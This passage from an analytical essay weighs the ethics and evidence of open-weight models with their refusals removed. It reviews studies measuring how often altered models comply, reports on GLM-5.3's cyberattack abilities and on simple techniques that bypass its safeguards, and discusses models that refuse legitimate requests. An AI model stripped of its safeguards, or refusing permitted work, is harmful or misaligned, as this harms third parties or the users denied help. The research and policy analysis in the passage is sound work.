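The case of GPT-4chan gives Hartford some support, because several people put copies online elsewhere after Hugging Face removed it. But knowing that somebody will publish a model doesn't make it right for any particular person to do so.

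### Two requests under three rules

A model could obey the user, apply its company's limits, or obey the user within limits set by society. The choice matters a great deal when, for example, a novelist asks for a violent scene or a user asks for fake messages from a former partner to send to that partner's friends.

A model that obeys its user will write a novelist's violent scene. A model that follows society's limits will also write it in any country that allows violent fiction. If the model follows its company's limits, the result depends on the company. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier set of OpenAI's rules, which allowed gore in fitting contexts, and a novel is one of those. All three rules can therefore allow the scene. When a model refuses anyway, either it has misapplied its rules or the company is more cautious than the society around it, and no third party benefits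 from the refusal.

The rules lead to different results in the former partner's case. A model that obeys its user will write the messages, and the law can deal with the user later if anyone finds out. A company with any limits on harassment would want its model to refuse. Society would also want it to refuse, since nearly everyone condemns this kind of deception. The messages harm at least the former partner and the friends who believe them, and the user can't consent for either.

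This assumes that the user admits what the messages are for. Suppose they ask only for a few texts in which a woman called Anna cancels plans with her friends and insults them. A novelist might ask for the same thing, and the model couldn't tell the two apart, so it would have to either refuse the novelist or help the impersonator. Limits on a model are therefore most useful against people who state their purpose, or whose request is dangerous whatever the purpose.

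Society's judgement is also a less reliable guide than the example suggests. Nearly every society condemns impersonating a former partner, but some also punish people who criticise the king. A model that applied all local laws would refuse the protest flyers in the Oversight Board's test. Gabriel and Keeling say that new technologies must respect rights. That constraint would protect the former partner's privacy and could protect the protester too, though governments disagree about which rights people have.

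### User freedom within company limits

The big companies now say they want something between full obedience and full control. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Weidmann also uses the word "tool". But OpenAI says it aims to maximise users' autonomy only as far as is safe and feasible.

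The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in any conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's, and finally default guidelines that any of the others can change. The developer has roughly the same place as Dolphin's system owner, and the main difference from Dolphin is the root rules.

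OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness and harm minimisation conflict in the case of the former partner, so the list alone doesn't determine what the model should do.

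OpenAI also accepts part of Hartford's argument about values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants models to follow the order of authority "even when some people might disagree with the result". It reasons that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged to be good, the company would end up deciding what is moral.

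Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Businesses can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the limits the business sets. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply to everyone. But Anthropic relies more on the model's ethical judgement than OpenAI does, and allows Claude to decline work it considers wrong. Someone who doesn't want a model to argue with him would therefore consider Anthropic's approach worse than OpenAI's.

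### Who has the standing to set the limits

The developers can accept these points about third parties and still ask why OpenAI should write the root rules. Wang and Göksel argue that all alignment is censorship, and that calling it "alignment" makes it sound wholly positive.

Gabriel and Keeling share some of this concern, although Gabriel works at Google DeepMind. They write that the principles behind models are often opaque and come partly from private decisions by developers. They think these principles would best come from a fair process of public deliberation whose results people actively endorse.

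OpenAI tried a modest version of this in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. In its release notes, the company credits this collective alignment project with several of the improvements made that September.

This gives OpenAI better information about what people want, and a published Spec gives outsiders something definite to criticise. But OpenAI chose the participants and the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt, so the public has no authority over the result. Gabriel and Keeling warn that the people consulted in this way may be quite unlike those the model later affects, and that combining their answers can drown out minorities. Even a representative sample could outvote Hartford, who wanted every group to have its own model, so it would do little to satisfy him.

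Still, a company doesn't always need a public mandate to refuse a request. A locksmith can turn away a burglar without one, and OpenAI can likewise decline to write the former partner's messages. This argument is weaker for refusals built into a model that someone has downloaded.

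## Evidence on harm and on whether restrictions work

Removing refusals from a downloaded model hurts third parties only if it leads to harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Nobody has measured this directly, because people run these models on their own computers, where no company can see the requests. Researchers have instead counted altered models, tested which requests the models will answer, and examined the software people build with them.

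### Counting altered models and testing them

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download models. By September 2025 they had at least 43 million downloads in total. By comparison, one unaltered Qwen model had 38 million. Download counts can also include the same person many times. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include models that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

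Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent of the prompts and the altered models with 80.0 percent. An earlier draft gave 74.1 percent for the altered models, and some later work quotes that figure. For harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent.

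GPT-5 graded the answers, and its ratings matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Some ask for help with fraud or making methamphetamine, but others ask for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty or a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, because Chinese rules treat such writing as unsafe. A model that writes the poem counts as less safe. Partial answers also count as compliance, as do instructions that wouldn't work.

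Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for criminal use. They counted 11,598 models without safeguards, inferring this from each model's description and from the models and datasets it was built on. The count overstates how many models had safeguards removed, because it includes base models such as Mistral 7B, which never had any. In tests with 55 harmful prompts, 84 of the uncensored models answered 69.3 percent on average, compared with 23.1 percent for 22 models with safeguards. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer.

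Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites running on uncensored models, of which 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings about uncensored models. Most advertised applications, including some for writing malicious code, and in others experienced users taught newcomers to build their own. This is good evidence that criminals are interested in the models, but the study doesn't show how many crimes followed. It also counts all adult role-play as malicious. Almost nobody would defend prompts about child sexual abuse, which were reported on one role-play service, but Hartford listed erotic role-play in general as a legitimate use.

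The most recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which other people made so the models would run on ordinary computers. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. An AI classifier labelled 411 of them, or 25 percent, explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 "ambiguous".

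No human checked the classifier's labels. It didn't label any application harmless, although about a sixth were document-processing tools. Human reviewers working with Lin and colleagues judged only 14 of 229 GitHub applications (about 6 percent) malicious and described most of the rest as benign.

The two groups also meant different things by "malicious". All 14 applications Lin's reviewers picked out were for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler. 10a Labs was mainly concerned with hacking, fraud and malware. Its 25 percent is a rough estimate of how many developers advertise a harmful purpose, not of how many people use the applications. Most may have few users, since all 1,643 together had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, or an average of about seven each.

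### From compliance to harm

A model that answers a harmful request hasn't necessarily caused any harm. The asker may be curious, the answer may be wrong, or the same answer may be a web search away. The harm that altered models add can be estimated by multiplying four quantities:

- the number of harmful requests
- the rise in the share of those requests that models answer
- the share of askers who couldn't have found equally good help elsewhere
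- the chance that the help leads to harm

At Sokhansanj's rates, unaltered models would answer 192 of 1,000 unsafe requests and altered models would answer 800, a difference of 608. If 5 percent of the people who got those extra answers had no equally good alternative, the alterations would make a difference in about 30 cases. If 50 percent had none, the number would be 304. Both percentages are assumptions used only to illustrate the calculation.

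With the rates Lin and colleagues measured, the rise would be 462 answers, and the results would be about 23 and 231. Switching between the studies changes the estimate by about a quarter, while switching between the assumptions changes it tenfold. So more tests of compliance would do little to settle the dispute. The first, third and fourth quantities matter more, and researchers know very little about them.

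The third quantity surely varies with the request. Someone who wants an insulting limerick can write one or ask Grok, so an altered model adds almost nothing. Someone who wants a working attack on a particular company's computers may have no other way to get it. Harms also vary in size, so a very small chance of a very large harm can outweigh thousands of minor ones.

The answer also depends on whether we consider one developer's contribution or all developers' combined. If one developer deletes an altered model, its users can switch to thousands of others, so that developer's contribution is close to zero. The same argument applies to every developer, but if all the models disappeared at once, many users would have no alternative. Hartford's remark that nobody can stop this is therefore a much stronger defence of a single publisher than of the whole practice.

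### Marginal risk as models improve

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for this kind of comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined *marginal risk* as the harm that open models add beyond the harm people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

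This was a fair challenge to critics who treated every alarming answer as a new danger, but open models can now do work that a search engine can't. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help, an ability they had first seen five months earlier in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against the safeguarded Claude models.

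Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multistage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

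The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year, and this seems to hold in cybersecurity too. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from February 2026, and on another measure it matched one from November 2025, a lag of roughly four to seven months.

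A lag of a few months is still useful. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who had about five months before attackers had a comparable model. In that time they found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, though finding a weakness doesn't ensure that every user installs the repair.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks even with its own safeguards in place, so the GLM results don't show that removing refusals is what makes a model dangerous. If the unaltered model already helps, a developer who removes its remaining refusals adds little risk, and most of the added risk comes from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights. If a capable model refused reliably, the person who removed its refusals would be responsible for much more of the risk.

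The public record so far contains few signs of disaster. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

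### Reported misuse and beneficial use

The known cases of misuse are anecdotes. NPR reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. A user on a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's limits to make scam calls, and another recommended Weidmann's tool, Heretic. Several users on X said they had made pornography with altered models.

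These reports show that some people with bad intentions look for models without refusals, but none shows an attack or fraud that succeeded because of such a model. The chat-room member may have been boasting, and the advice on the forum may have led to nothing. NPR also noted that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence, so refusals don't reliably stop a determined user.

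The evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, said police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Models have refused legitimate requests from student defenders, which shows that the need is real. The uses Schwartz and Hunter describe are plausible, but neither man said how many crimes had been prevented.

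Evidence about how AI affects computer defence in general is stronger. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who used to lead Meta's testing of AI cyber capabilities, says AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it finds so many bugs for them to fix. He also expects governments to turn open-weight models into powerful weapons. The DeepLearning.AI opinion piece *when guardrails go wrong* argues that an accidental attack on Hugging Face shows how open models make defence easier.

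Much of this supports giving defenders capable models, which is different from removing refusals for everyone. The 10,000 weaknesses came from a closed model that Anthropic had given to selected users. Open models have the advantage for defenders whom no company has given such access, such as a small hospital's IT staff or a security researcher in a country the company doesn't serve. The developers' case is strongest for these defenders, but nobody has counted how many there are.

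Open models also have a political benefit, which is hard to weigh against a count of crimes. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Her argument is about open models generally, and an open model can still refuse some requests.

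### Taking models down

Anthropic can close the account of anyone it finds misusing Claude, but nobody can revoke access to a model that someone has already downloaded. A hosting site can only make the model harder for other people to find.

One account responsible for 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all its models, after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies remain available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms, so deleting the original is unlikely to remove a popular model from circulation.

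A site that wanted to do more could focus on the people who make the copies. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, and Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts were responsible for 85.8 percent of downloads. Removing those accounts would disrupt the supply for a while, but it would also remove many models that people use lawfully, and other volunteers could take over the work.

Making a model harder to find can still reduce its use. New GitHub applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs found that the growth accelerated in mid-2025, as Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command, was maturing. Heretic, which helped raise the output of new uncensored models from about 89 a month to 338, arrived in November 2025, after the boom in applications had started.

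The timing suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models, although general enthusiasm for AI was also growing. If convenience does matter more, takedowns would put off casual users, including some who would have sent a cruel message on impulse. They would do much less to stop an organised criminal group, which needs only one copy and has time to look for it. A novelist who wants a murder scene is more like the casual user and might also give up.

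Hugging Face doesn't apply its rules evenly. It blocked GPT-4chan completely in 2022, but it generally acts only after users report a model. Lin and colleagues found that the site had labelled only 16.5 percent of their uncensored models as unsuitable for all audiences. This figure overstates the gap, because their list includes ordinary base models that may need no label. Still, in November 2026 the publication Transformer reported that the site appeared to host many models that people could use for cyberattacks.

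Restricting only models built for harmful purposes is workable when a model's description advertises fraud. It doesn't settle what to do about a general model like Dolphin, which 10a Labs found in 30 percent of the applications it surveyed. Novelists and programmers can use the same model as a malware author, and in the malicious tools the survey examined, the harmful part was the software and instructions built around the model.

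### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training text. The model would then have no refusal for anyone to remove. It could try to follow a request for a biological weapon but would lack the information to help. NPR reports that, in early research, filtering out material on biological weapons made models give information that could be used to cause harm less often.

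Leaving material out of a model's training data might satisfy both sides better than refusals do. The model doesn't argue with its user, and nobody can restore the missing knowledge just by changing how the model responds to requests. Somebody could still train it on the missing material or give it the relevant documents, but they would have to find that material first, and many people who can download a model couldn't do so. Weidmann could fairly object that a company is still deciding what people may learn, and less visibly, since users can at least see that a limit exists when a model refuses.

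Filtering suits subjects where most of the harm depends on a small body of specialised knowledge. It is harder to apply to cybersecurity, because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. It can't prevent harassment, because a model can imitate somebody's former partner if it can write convincing text messages, and novelists want that same ability.

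### What developers and governments have done

The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote in August 2026 that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to complete security checks and strengthen its safeguards. The company also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety. The delay was a change in practice, but Anthropic's test a month later suggests that the strengthened safeguards weren't very strong.

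Laws can target the user or the distributor. Existing laws against fraud, threats and hacking already cover users without restricting the novelist, but they mostly apply after the harm is done. A law against distributors could prevent some of that harm. The small number of busy accounts would make it easier to enforce. But Sokhansanj could only tentatively identify some of the people behind those accounts, and others could publish from another country.

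Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform. Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that it hosted 1,670 of the models they studied. Some of these would be ordinary base models, so the figure isn't a count of violations, but it gives little reason to think that a hosting rule in one country would keep altered models out of reach.

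Members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models in April 2026, and one of them, Andy Ogles, said it was frightening how readily available the software was. That June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the agencies' call to action as an admission that governments can no longer reserve these abilities for people with good intentions.

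Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, likewise wants the debate to move beyond keeping the best models from attackers. This is sensible for computer systems, because an organisation can repair its software whatever model the attacker has. But Saxe also expects criminals to use altered open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. Victims of these scams have fewer defences, because a software update can't protect them from being deceived.
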